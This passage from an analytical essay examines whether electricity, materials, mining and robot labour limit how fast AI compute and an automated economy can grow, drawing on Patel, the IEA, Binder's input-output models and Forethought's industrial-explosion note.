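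The queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. In Texas, large customers had asked for 63 gigawatts by the end of 2024 and 474 gigawatts by June 2026, more than five times the state's record peak demand. About 90% of this was for data centres. In *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, McEntush (2026) explains that developers routinely apply for several sites at once, often without a customer, and that planners can't tell which applications are serious. Texas has since frozen new permits.

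Cooling has become harder because each rack of servers uses far more power than before. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can draw 142 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so plumbers have to bring pipes to every rack. Spencer and Singh report that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expect it to rise another fourfold by 2027.

AI training also makes power demand jump. At one site, demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, but a gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a cold start. Sites therefore need batteries to cover the gap, particularly if they generate their own electricity.

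Builders can save time by moving work off the site. Patel expects factories in Asia to ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network equipment already fitted, which would leave much less wiring and plumbing for the crew in Texas. About 5,000 people worked at the Abilene site at its peak, so the saving could be large.

### Whether power or chips sets the limit now

Patel thinks chips are the biggest bottleneck and that American companies will get the power they need. Only three manufacturers make the most efficient large gas turbines, but he counts 16 that sell some kind of gas-fired generating equipment. Data centres can run on converted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He expects each of these to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and hundreds in total. About half of new data-centre capacity would then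 generate its own power.

He also thinks the existing grid has a lot of spare capacity, because utilities size it for the hottest days of the year. He estimates that if batteries or rarely used power plants covered the few hours of peak demand, about 20% of the US grid's roughly one terawatt would become available to data centres. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

On-site power costs more than grid power, but probably not enough to deter AI companies. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 chip from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. But Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas power costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Electricity at three to four times the price would bring the cost of running an H100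 to about $1.60–1.70 an hour, which is still well below the $2.40 an hour that some AI companies pay to rent one.

The stronger objection is that the equipment will not arrive in time. Xinhua reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and will be 70 gigawatts short. On-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects reduce the shortfall to 33 gigawatts, which is still a third of demand. This estimate already allows for much of the equipment that Patel is counting on.

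Spencer and Singh are also far more cautious than Patel about on-site gas. They project that data centres worldwide will have 15–27 gigawatts of it by 2030, enough to serve 9–20 gigawatts of demand. The rest is spare capacity, which is needed because a gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time. A one-gigawatt data centre that relies on its own plant therefore needs 1.3–1.7 gigawatts of turbines. The IEA also used satellites to track 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, down from nearly 90% a year earlier, and the completed share had stayed at about 5%.

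Patel's estimate is based on orders, which customers can cancel, while the IEA's is based on visible construction, which lags behind orders. Converted engines can be running in about two years, so much of the capacity for 2030 did not need to be under construction in February 2026, and the IEA's range could turn out too low. But actual capacity would have to be ten times the IEA's range to match Patel's hundreds of gigawatts, and many of the projects are waiting for the same turbines as other buyers.

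The best direct evidence that a lack of power already holds back AI comes from Amazon. In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails showing that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, was keeping some GB300 racks in warehouses because the data centres meant for them had floor space but not enough electricity. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of the racks in August and about $3 billion worth in each month after that. Wallstreetcn's *媒体爆料* (2026) adds that AWS managers had promised in 2023 to end the capacity shortage before 2027, and now expect demand to exceed supply in 2027 too.

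Amazon replied that it is good practice to keep finished hardware close to where it will be installed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails do not show that all the racks were idle. The racks would also need fairly little power compared with the 13.9 gigawatts Amazon already operates. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including the building, so $5 billion worth of racks would need somewhat more than 0.1 gigawatts.

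Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, gives a much larger estimate. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports his figure of $200–300 billion worth of chips in storage or without power across the industry. That would equal three to five quarters of worldwide spending on AI chips at the rate of late 2025, which seems too high given that the industry keeps bidding for more chips. Chips also sit idle for other reasons. Patel says about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need reseating or replacing after installation, and some cloud companies take six months to get new chips working.

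Rental prices also don't show whether power or chips are in short supply. The hourly price of a B200 chip rose about 40% from its low in January 2026, to $6.01 in October. Wallstreetcn attributes the rise to a shortage of chips that have electricity to run, but a shortage of the chips themselves would also have raised prices.

People disagree partly because the limits on chips and power are close together. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory will limit new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year worldwide through 2027. Patel estimates that the United States alone is adding about 20 gigawatts this year. Even with unlimited power, the world could not install much more than it does now, and many American sites could not switch on extra chips if they had them.

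Waiting for electricity slows the growth of compute only if the wait keeps getting longer. If every chip waits six months and compute doubles every nine months, the compute in operation is about 37% lower than it would otherwise be, but it grows just as fast. Nobody has published figures that show whether the wait is getting longer. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Goldman Sachs expects only half of the planned data-centre capacity to be built in the near term, but also that chipmakers have not yet warned of a problem.

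Some of the more alarming figures are wrong. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* compares two growth rates, 19% a year for data-centre demand and 2% for the grid, but demand itself is not ten times supply.

### Where AI could save months

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data centre about $10 billion in revenue. Builders therefore have a strong incentive to use AI wherever it helps them open sooner, but in most of the cases below it mainly saves staff time.

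**Grid-connection studies** are one of the clearest cases where software can save months. In 2025, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported that in a trial, software from Pearl Street Technologies took about ten days to reproduce the first phase of a connection study that had taken nearly two years. The software mainly automates engineering calculations, so the result is better evidence of how much of the delay was office work than of what recent AI models add.

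If a substation needs a new transformer, the customer still has to wait two or three years for it, however quickly the study is done. AI could also lengthen the queue by making applications easier to write. Texas would gain more from removing speculative projects from the queue, for example by requiring larger deposits, than from faster calculations.

Licensing documents for nuclear plants run to thousands of pages. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports for a licence application, which people then check. They did not report a measurement of how many months it saves. The tool saves the applicant effort, but a reactor will start operating sooner only if the regulator also reviews the application faster, and the reactor must still be built after that. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had agreements, many of them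 conditional, to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors. Spencer and Singh do not expect the first of these to start operating until around 2030.

**Better grid operation** could free transmission capacity without new lines. Operators usually set a line's current limit by assuming hot, still weather. Sensors and forecasting software let them send more current on cool or windy days. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity worldwide. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says a lack of digital skills and data is holding back the use of AI in the energy sector.

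**Flexible demand** may save the most time, because a data centre that can reduce its consumption at peak hours may not have to wait for grid upgrades. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by using less when the grid is strained. That is more than twice Morgan Stanley's estimate of the remaining shortfall, but far less than the 200 gigawatts that Patel hopes to free.

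The Phoenix cluster used only a few hundred kilowatts, thousands of times less than a gigawatt site would. Norris and colleagues also did not check whether local lines could carry the extra power. Still, regulators have begun to accept the idea. McEntush reports that Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on the condition that it can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. How many months are saved depends on such rules as much as on software.

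**Power-plant design** matters little for the current shortage, because manufacturers already have good turbine designs. Spencer and Singh put the leading producers' capacity at 50–60 gigawatts a year. US customers ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025 and made up roughly 40% of the market, so worldwide orders came to about 135 gigawatts, more than two years of production. An AI-designed turbine would face the same backlog. AI could help more by finding ways to manufacture existing designs faster, but no measured result shows how much.

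**Control of fusion plasma** has produced some of the most impressive experiments. A tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold very hot gas in place, and the gas easily becomes unstable. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that an AI controller trained in simulation could run all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak and hold the plasma in several different shapes. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used AI at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. Both methods spare researchers effort and failed runs. Neither will help power a data centre due to open in 2028, because fusion is still experimental and a power plant would also need materials, fuel systems and years of construction.

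### How energy payback time caps growth

If robots and AI removed all of these queues, the supply of power could still not grow at any speed, because it takes energy to build power plants. The *energy payback time* is how long a generator must run to produce as much energy as it took to build:

T = energy needed to build the generator / energy it delivers per year

maximum growth rate = 1/T

Suppose T is two years and all the electricity goes into building more generators. In one year, the existing generators supply enough energy to build half as many again. With continuous reinvestment, capacity grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles every T × ln 2, or about 17 months. Using electricity for anything else, including running AI, slows this growth.

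In June 2026, Damon Binder used this limit to study how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow. He used 2017 US data on what each industry buys from the others, and assumed that robots and computers do all the work and factories run at emergency pace. If today's type of solar farm supplies the electricity, power generation has a payback time of about 1.6 years, so it cannot double in less than about 13 months. Machine-tool makers, by comparison, could replace their own equipment in about a month, so electricity would limit the growth of the whole economy.

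Fossil fuels recover the energy used to produce them much sooner. Binder calculates that oil and gas extraction takes about 40 days. He excludes them as an energy source for sustained growth because reserves are finite and the emissions would be enormous.

The cap does not restrict data centres yet. According to Epoch AI, their power needs have roughly doubled every year, slightly faster than Binder's solar economy could grow. This is possible because AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, and the rest of the economy supplies the energy to build new power plants. The payback time would matter once AI and the factories that serve it used a large share of all power.

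### A solar system built to last one year

Binder then asks how short the payback time could become. Today's solar panels contain glass, metal and other materials that protect them for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors, so he designs everything to last one year. Replacing it takes little energy. If a system takes ten days to generate the energy used to build it, building its replacement uses about 3% of a year's output.

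His panel is a thin plastic film that machines unroll on the ground and staple down. The calculation runs as follows.

1. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.
2. The panel converts 25% of this, and dust, heat and wiring take away a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts.
3. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 megajoules, or about 0.10 megajoules per watt.
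4. Batteries for the night, extra panels to charge them, voltage converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line bring the total to 0.90 megajoules per watt.
5. One watt delivers 0.90 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

The power line accounts for more than half of this. If factories stood next to the panels, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days, including the batteries.

Several parts of the system do not yet exist at scale. The panels use two layers of *perovskite*, a crystal that absorbs sunlight in films half a micrometre thick. These cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers do not mass-produce them as cheap film. The iron-air batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, much less than a year. Binder also assumes plentiful robot labour to make and install everything. He designed the system with the help of a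 language model, and nobody has built it.

The 10.4 days cover the energy in the panels, lines and batteries, but not in the factories, mines and vehicles that produce them. Normally, this hardly matters, because a factory runs for decades and its energy cost is spread over a huge output. In a fast-growing economy, most factories are new and have produced little. Binder represents this with a term that rises with the growth rate g:

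T = 10.4 + 154g, with g = 1/T

Here T is in days and g is growth per day. The number 154 combines the energy that each production step uses with the time its equipment must run to repay its own energy. Aluminium smelting contributes most to this number. The solution is g = 0.054, which raises the payback time from 10.4 days to nearly 19.

Delays slow growth further. Refining copper, for example, takes about a week, and a solar field completed at sunset produces no electricity until morning. Meanwhile, the energy already used on materials still being processed yields nothing.

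| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 9 days |
| Energy to build the factories and vehicles as well | 13 days |
| Factories and vehicles, with processing and construction delays | 16 days |
| All of these, with 12 days of transport or waiting at every link | up to about a month |

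The result can hold even if the energy figures are badly wrong. If the system took five times as much energy to build, its payback time would be 52 days, still a small fraction of 1.6 years. The assumed delays are more doubtful, because Binder allows at most 12 days between one production step and the next, while buyers now wait two or three years for a transformer. Most of that wait is time spent in a queue, which more factories could remove, but his calculation assumes those factories can be added within weeks wherever they are needed.

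It therefore sets an upper limit on growth rather than predicting it. Energy alone would not prevent a highly automated economy from doubling its power supply every few weeks. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more, because they need longer supply chains. Known reserves of the iodine and caesium in his panels would also run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply.

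## Finding new materials and supplying enough of the old ones

Binder's solar film raises two separate problems. Manufacturers would have to learn to mass-produce perovskite cells, which requires discovery and development. Miners would also have to supply enough iodine and caesium for the cells, and people already know how to use these materials but may not be able to get them in time.

A new material goes through five steps before it can be used in a chip or a power plant. Researchers propose a compound, make a sample and measure its properties. A manufacturer then qualifies the material and produces it in volume. Qualifying it means showing that it works with everything else in the product and keeps working for years. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives 10–20 years as the typical time from laboratory discovery to commercial product. So far, AI has had most of its effect on the first step, proposing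 compounds.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and the argument over what is new

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable, or on the *convex hull*, if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements has a lower energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, about 0.2% of the stable ones.

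Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. The Stack reports that one problem was that many entries give each metal its own fixed place in the crystal, although similar metals often share places at random. The disordered version may be a material that chemists have known for decades. DeepMind stood by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic.

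*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds of this kind.

1. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five recipes for each target, and a second model chooses the temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, then heat them for four hours.
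3. Another robot grinds the product and measures it with X-rays, and software works out which compounds it contains.
4. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, an algorithm picks new ingredients and avoids reactions that have already led nowhere.

According to the corrected paper, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days, although only 30% of its 353 recipes worked. Slow reactions explained 11 of the 17 clear failures. People later made two of the failed targets by regrinding the powder and heating it further, which the robots could not do.

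The original paper claimed 41 new compounds. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new: about two thirds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew, and earlier papers had reported most of the rest. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, and they stopped counting four compounds that they could not confirm from the X-ray data.

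For AI's supply chain, novelty matters less than whether robots can make a compound that someone wants. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day and attempted 57 target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals, and a thousand would need less than four months. Spending on more laboratories could therefore greatly shorten the time needed to make samples. But the A-Lab handles only powders that survive in air, and it tested only whether a compound had formed, not whether it was useful.

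### What laboratories have made since

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, and eight of the compounds formed an ordered structure close to the prediction. Earlier papers had reported three of those eight, another three were entirely new, and two fell in between. Most of the other 26 came out disordered or split into several compounds.

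The paper also reviews earlier tests, whose results vary greatly. Gautier and colleagues chose one well-understood family of compounds. Narayan and colleagues looked for sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements that had no known compounds. Prein and colleagues took their targets from a database.

| Test | Attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
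| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, some of them disordered | Disputed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Better filtering might raise these success rates with little extra work. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their 34 targets met three conditions. A model predicted a low chance of disorder, the compound lay below the hull in one database, and its vibrating atoms would not drift out of position. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Attempting only those 11 would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73%, but the team chose the conditions after seeing the results, so the filter still needs to be tested on new compounds.

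Generative models propose crystals from scratch, but the number of proposals is a poor measure of how many new ideas they produce. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined the output of five models and found that 81–92% of the crystals either duplicated the training data or could be derived from it by swapping one element for another. These proposals may still be worthwhile, since chemists have found many useful compounds by the same kind of swap. Microsoft's MatterGen proposed a disordered tantalum–chromium oxide that chemists had already made in 1971.

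Language-model agents can now do the desk work of finding new materials in minutes or days. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to a database of about 15 million calculations and asked it for an untried solar-cell material. The agent took 4 minutes and 20 seconds. In that time it rejected its first choice because the reaction to make it would release too little energy to keep the atoms in order. Its second choice was a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, with half the zinc atoms missing. Pires and colleagues point out that checking a synthesis still requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

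Some proposed materials look unworkable before anyone tries to make them. *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* (2026) describes how more than 90 AI agents found two candidate materials for magnetic memory in three days. One needs its manganese and iron atoms arranged in a perfect checkerboard. That pattern breaks down at about 680 °C, but making such an oxide takes 900–1,300 °C. Chemists had already made the other material in 1999, but nobody has measured the property that would make it useful.

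The clearest test of AI on chip materials is *Material Discovery Bench*, from the startup Discovered Materials. AI models search for insulators that conduct heat well, which would let chipmakers stack memory directly on top of logic without overheating it. Seven models found more than 500 candidates that passed the calculations. The grader, a language model using criteria written by specialists, rated only one candidate's recipe worth attempting, and the company is still trying to make that material. Stronger models have appeared since. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that in November 2026 co-founder Advaith Sridhar expected an industrially useful material in less than a year.

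Automated laboratories have become much faster at narrow jobs. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. Radical AI, a New York company, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. A robot at Shanxi University stacked about 100 samples of twisted graphene, which is delicate work by hand, in roughly 200 hours. *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*, in Global Times, reports that the team also made devices at the angle where graphene can carry current without resistance, and that nine of the 16 they measured did so.

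Speed helps less when nearly every experiment contains the same mistake. In a project by Google and the company Molecule.one to find a new chemical reaction, nearly all of the first 384 robotic experiments included two incompatible ingredients, which chemists discovered only afterwards. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of 96 attempts worked in the next round, and that the whole project still took only a month.

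A confirmed discovery may also have no practical use. AI helped select two superconductors that researchers at Rice University then made and tested, but both materials superconduct only below 1 kelvin, according to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026). Cooling a power line to that temperature would cost far more than it saved.

### The study that MIT disavowed

None of these results shows how much more a company's researchers achieve with AI. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the one study that seemed, for a few months, to show this. It examined an AI tool at an unnamed US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the study claimed gains of 44% in new materials, 39% in patents and 17% in product innovations.

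Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, had praised the study. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Acemoglu and Autor later came to doubt the study and reported their concerns to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The author had already left the university. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy.

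The paper's 44% figure still circulates. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) credits an identical figure to the research firm Cypris, and the match suggests that it comes from the same study.

Without the paper, optimists in the bottleneck debate can't cite its large measured gain, and sceptics can't cite the apparent shrinking of that gain from 44% at discovery to 17% at the product stage, which is what bottlenecks later in development would produce. The remaining evidence consists of counts of samples and experiments, which can't be converted into products per year.

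### From a list of oxides to a working chip

Hafnium oxide is one material that did reach the fab. A transistor switches on and off through an electrode called the gate, and for decades chipmakers insulated the gate with silicon dioxide. By 2003, the silicon dioxide layer was about five atoms thick and leaked current. A thicker layer of hafnium oxide can let the gate control the transistor just as well.

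| Step | What happened | Time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | In 1996, Hubbard and Schlom published a list of oxides that might be stable against silicon, including hafnium oxide | | Little, since the list already existed |
| Make and measure | In November 2003, Intel announced transistors that performed well | About 7 years | Choosing, making and testing samples |
| Qualify | In January 2007, Intel showed working processors | About 3 years | Analysis, but less of the testing |
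| Produce in volume | In November 2007, the processors went on sale | 10 months | Scheduling and fault-finding |

Hubbard and Schlom had worked from tables of known energies, so even in 1996 proposing a candidate was quicker than making it work, which took seven years. Early transistors with the new oxide were slow and hard to switch, partly because the oxide worked badly with the silicon gate on top. Intel's researchers also had to replace that gate with metal, using a different metal for each of the two kinds of transistor on a chip. A database of stable crystals would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from the contact between two materials.

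If AI and automated laboratories had made the seven years ten times shorter and changed nothing else, the whole process would have taken 4.7 years instead of 11, making it about 2.3 times as fast. The other four years were mostly spent on the kind of work with test wafers that limits process research in fabs. A material closely related to one already in use should get through that work sooner. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) applies MatterGen to compounds of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, which existing fabs can already handle. A new element would also need suppliers, new equipment and proof that it does not contaminate the rest of the production line.

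### Mines and single sources

Supplying more of a known material can take even longer. In 2021, the IEA found that large mines had taken an average of 16.5 years from the discovery of a deposit to first production. Exploration and feasibility studies took more than 12 of those years, and planning and building the mine took about four. A company can add supply faster by expanding an existing mine or developing a deposit it already knows well.

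Chips need little material, but the purity required makes supply difficult. A standard silicon wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 231,000 wafers that Patel counts for a gigawatt data centre weigh about 30 tonnes in total. Wafer makers melt their silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from one small district around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped mining there in September 2024. Production resumed within weeks and stocks covered the gap, but a year-long closure would have been far more serious.

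China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, which is used in power converters and in the lasers that link chips in a data centre. It began requiring export licences in 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban a year later. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, a plentiful ore, into alumina for aluminium, and refineries in other countries could extract it if they installed the equipment. AI might find a cheaper extraction process or a substitute, but the quickest remedy is to install that equipment before a shortage begins.

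Dysprosium, a rare earth, is harder to replace. It makes up 2–4% of the magnets that keep their strength in hot motors, and most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It always occurs mixed with other rare earths. Binder estimates that an economy that badly needed dysprosium would have to process 50–100 times the dysprosium's weight in other material and throw most of that away.

### Poorer ores and scarce elements

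Binder has also calculated how much harder mining would become if AI and robots made the economy grow quickly. Miners take the richest ore first. When ore is half as rich, they must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which roughly doubles the capital they need. His figures for copper follow.

| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Capital per tonne, compared with today |
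|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are spread through the rock instead of forming separate grains of ore, and extracting them could take 100–1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch most wiring to aluminium long before they had to rely on such rock. Aluminium wires are thicker than copper ones but carry the same current at half the weight.

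Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron about 1.5 times as much. In his model, this lowers the yearly growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.77, and lengthens each doubling from 10.6 months to 10.8. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and a fast-growing industrial economy mostly needs iron, which is abundant.

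This calculation includes the cost of mining but not the time it takes to open a mine. Binder accounts for delays separately, but he assumes an average of six months for buildings and other structures, far less than today's mines take. If the economy doubled every year, it would be more than 90,000 times larger by the time a newly discovered deposit became a working mine at today's pace. Growth that fast is therefore possible only if mines open far sooner, and we can't tell from his figures on ore whether they would.

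Some elements could run out sooner than the common metals. The next table shows how many terawatts the known reserves of each material could support, based on Binder's material list for his one-year solar system. For comparison, the world now uses roughly 18 terawatts of energy of all kinds.

| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
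|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine would run short after about two doublings, and tin and nickel after nearly five. Yearly output is the tighter limit for iodine, because the first 18 terawatts would use about 50 years of production at the current rate. The same system would use only about eight months of the world's copper production.

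Reserves are also a poor measure of what the ground contains, because they include only ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Known copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves have more than tripled. Binder notes that iodine can come from seawater at a higher price and that a panel without caesium should be possible. Developing that panel would require the same slow steps from a promising compound to a factory.

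### AI in mineral exploration

AI has helped explorers choose where to drill, but its contribution is hard to measure. The best-known case is KoBold Metals, a US company that uses AI to predict where ore lies from old maps, drilling records and new surveys. In 2024, it announced that its Mingomba deposit in Zambia was one of the largest high-grade copper deposits in the world. Earlier companies had already found copper there, but KoBold's drilling showed how large and rich the deposit was. Nobody drilled a comparable site without AI, so it is unclear how much the software added.

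Finding more deposits would not by itself shorten the 16.5 years that the IEA counts from discovery to production. AI could save more time in the 12 years of exploration and feasibility work after discovery, by getting the same information from fewer drill holes. Halving that period would bring a mine into production in about 10 years instead of 16. KoBold plans to produce its first copper at Mingomba in the early 2030s, roughly a decade after it joined the project.

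## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Mines, fabs and power stations need people to build and run them, and the number of people is nearly fixed. A company that buys more excavators still has to find drivers for them. This limits how much a country can usefully invest, because if it built many more factories, they would stand empty for lack of workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

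Robots that could do all physical labour would remove this limit, because factories can make robots. Part of each year's output could go into more robots, which would build and staff more factories. Production would then compound until something else ran short. Researchers call this rapid, self-reinforcing growth an *industrial explosion*. Its possibility is the main reply to the bottleneck argument, since physical labour would become as abundant as cognitive labour.

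### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It advises them as they work and coordinates whole projects. Later, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines take over production, because small things are quicker to make.

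The note estimates that AI-directed workers could produce about ten times as much as today's workforce. This figure is rounded down from 12, the product of three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
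| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose office work AI takes over move to manual jobs |

Tenfold looks too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. They may also own better machines, which AI advice cannot provide. According to US statistics that Binder cites, a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. The third gain would require twice as many tools and workplaces, and the world has far fewer office workers than manual workers. If better management raised output 1.5-fold and the manual workforce grew by a quarter, the total gain would be just under twofold. Advanced fabs would gain even less, because their production lines already run almost without people.

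The note uses two methods to estimate how long robot factories would take to double the number of robots, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

- In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about 48% of their physical capital, meaning their buildings and machines. At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Working day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less.
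- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would cost far more than using existing ones, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

These estimates need corrections as large as the estimates themselves, so we can use them to distinguish a year from a decade, but not a year from six months. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years.

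Forethought expects the growth to accelerate, because robots become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries with data, costs halve after one to five doublings of production. If the first doubling takes a year, and both costs and doubling times halve after every three doublings, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The world would have 64 times as many robots after four and a half years. Continuing this pattern would require infinitely many robots by the end of year six, so a physical limit would have to end it before then.

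The note bases its estimate of the top speed on animals. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that very advanced machines might double in days or weeks. This is an argument about what physics allows, and it doesn't show how engineers would reach that speed from today's factories.

### The fastest growth an automated economy could sustain

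In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces these rough ratios with a model of 398 US industries. He assumes that machines do all the work but every industry keeps its current methods.

The model starts from the same 2017 data on purchases between industries as his study of energy payback. These *input-output tables* come from a survey of businesses that the government runs every five years. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

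Binder adds the equipment and buildings that each industry needs and how fast they wear out. If people consume nothing and the country doesn't trade, all output has one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D gives what it must spend on replacing worn-out capital.
- B gives the capital it needs for each dollar of yearly output.
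- g is the growth rate of the whole economy.

The equation has only one solution in which every industry produces something. In that solution, g is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest growth the economy can sustain if it reinvests everything. Suppose an economy has one industry, where each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 60 cents of capital. Reinvesting the remaining 45 cents expands capacity at a rate of 0.45/0.60, or 75%, a year, so output doubles in about 11 months.

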